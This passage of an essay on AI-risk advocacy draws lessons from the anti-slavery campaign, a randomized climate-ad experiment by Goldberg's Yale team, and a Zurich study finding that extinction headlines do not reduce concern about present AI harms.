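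Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, draws hope from the campaign against the British slave trade. Its organizers lobbied Parliament while building popular support, even though much of the economy depended on the trade. They began in 1787 and won their first major victory in 1807, again after about twenty years. Protests with smaller targets can succeed faster. Local opponents of data centers have already stopped individual projects, though their reasons were usually unrelated to AI risk.

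### Experiments on messengers and messages

Most advice about who should speak, and how, rests on anecdotes. One of the better tests is a trial that Matthew Goldberg and his colleagues at Yale ran in the summer of 2019. According to The Journalist's Resource, they chose two competitive congressional districts, near St. Louis and Atlanta, and randomly assigned zip codes within them to receive either a month of online advertising or none. The ads were short videos about climate change, with four speakers whom conservatives might trust: Inglis, the evangelical climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, a retired Air Force general, and the Republican head of a think tank. The general talked about military bases threatened by rising seas.

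According to Grist, an advertising company used models to find conservatives with middling views on climate, who are easier to persuade than committed skeptics. People in the areas where the ads ran received an average of about seven videos. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them in those areas.

| Belief after the campaign | Republicans, no ads | Republicans, ads | Democrats, no ads | Democrats, ads |
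|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | not reported | not reported |

These are large differences for a month of advertising, but the second survey included only 540 Republicans. With about 270 in each group, a 7-point gap could be chance, but a 16-point gap is much less likely to be. The researchers helped make the videos, and they don't know how long the effects lasted or whether the videos would work in strongly Republican districts.

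Democrats in the advertising areas were also more likely to accept the science, even though the ads weren't aimed at them. The conservative speakers evidently didn't put them off, which is some reassurance for anyone who worries that appearing on Beck's show would alienate the left.

Goldberg and his colleagues warn that changing people's beliefs doesn't always change which policies they support. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* reports a large gap in priorities from earlier research, in which 83 percent of Democrats but only 22 percent of Republicans thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress. Skocpol thought environmental groups spent far too much on polls and on finding the right phrases, because members of Congress respond to organized voters and know that most opinions in polls are shallow. By her reasoning,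 the videos would matter only if a local group then signed people up.

For AI, one of the larger experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as many critics of the 2023 statement feared. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. People were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

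This counts against a common objection to MIRI's blunt style and suggests that people who campaign on different AI risks need not compete for the public's concern. But as with the consensus messages about climate, worry is only a first step. Participants read headlines in a survey and saw no reply from an AI company or a politician, and the experiments ended before the incidents and the "hoax" posts of 2026.

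Goldberg's videos tried to convince Republicans that climate change is a danger. Many Republicans already believe AI is dangerous, and the parties differ more over whether to slow down when China might not. A retired general may be a good person to discuss that question, though it is harder than whether the seas are rising. Campaigners could test advertisements featuring him in the same way, by showing them in randomly chosen zip codes. They should then ask residents whether they would support a slowdown even if it cost America some of its lead, and ask again a few months later.
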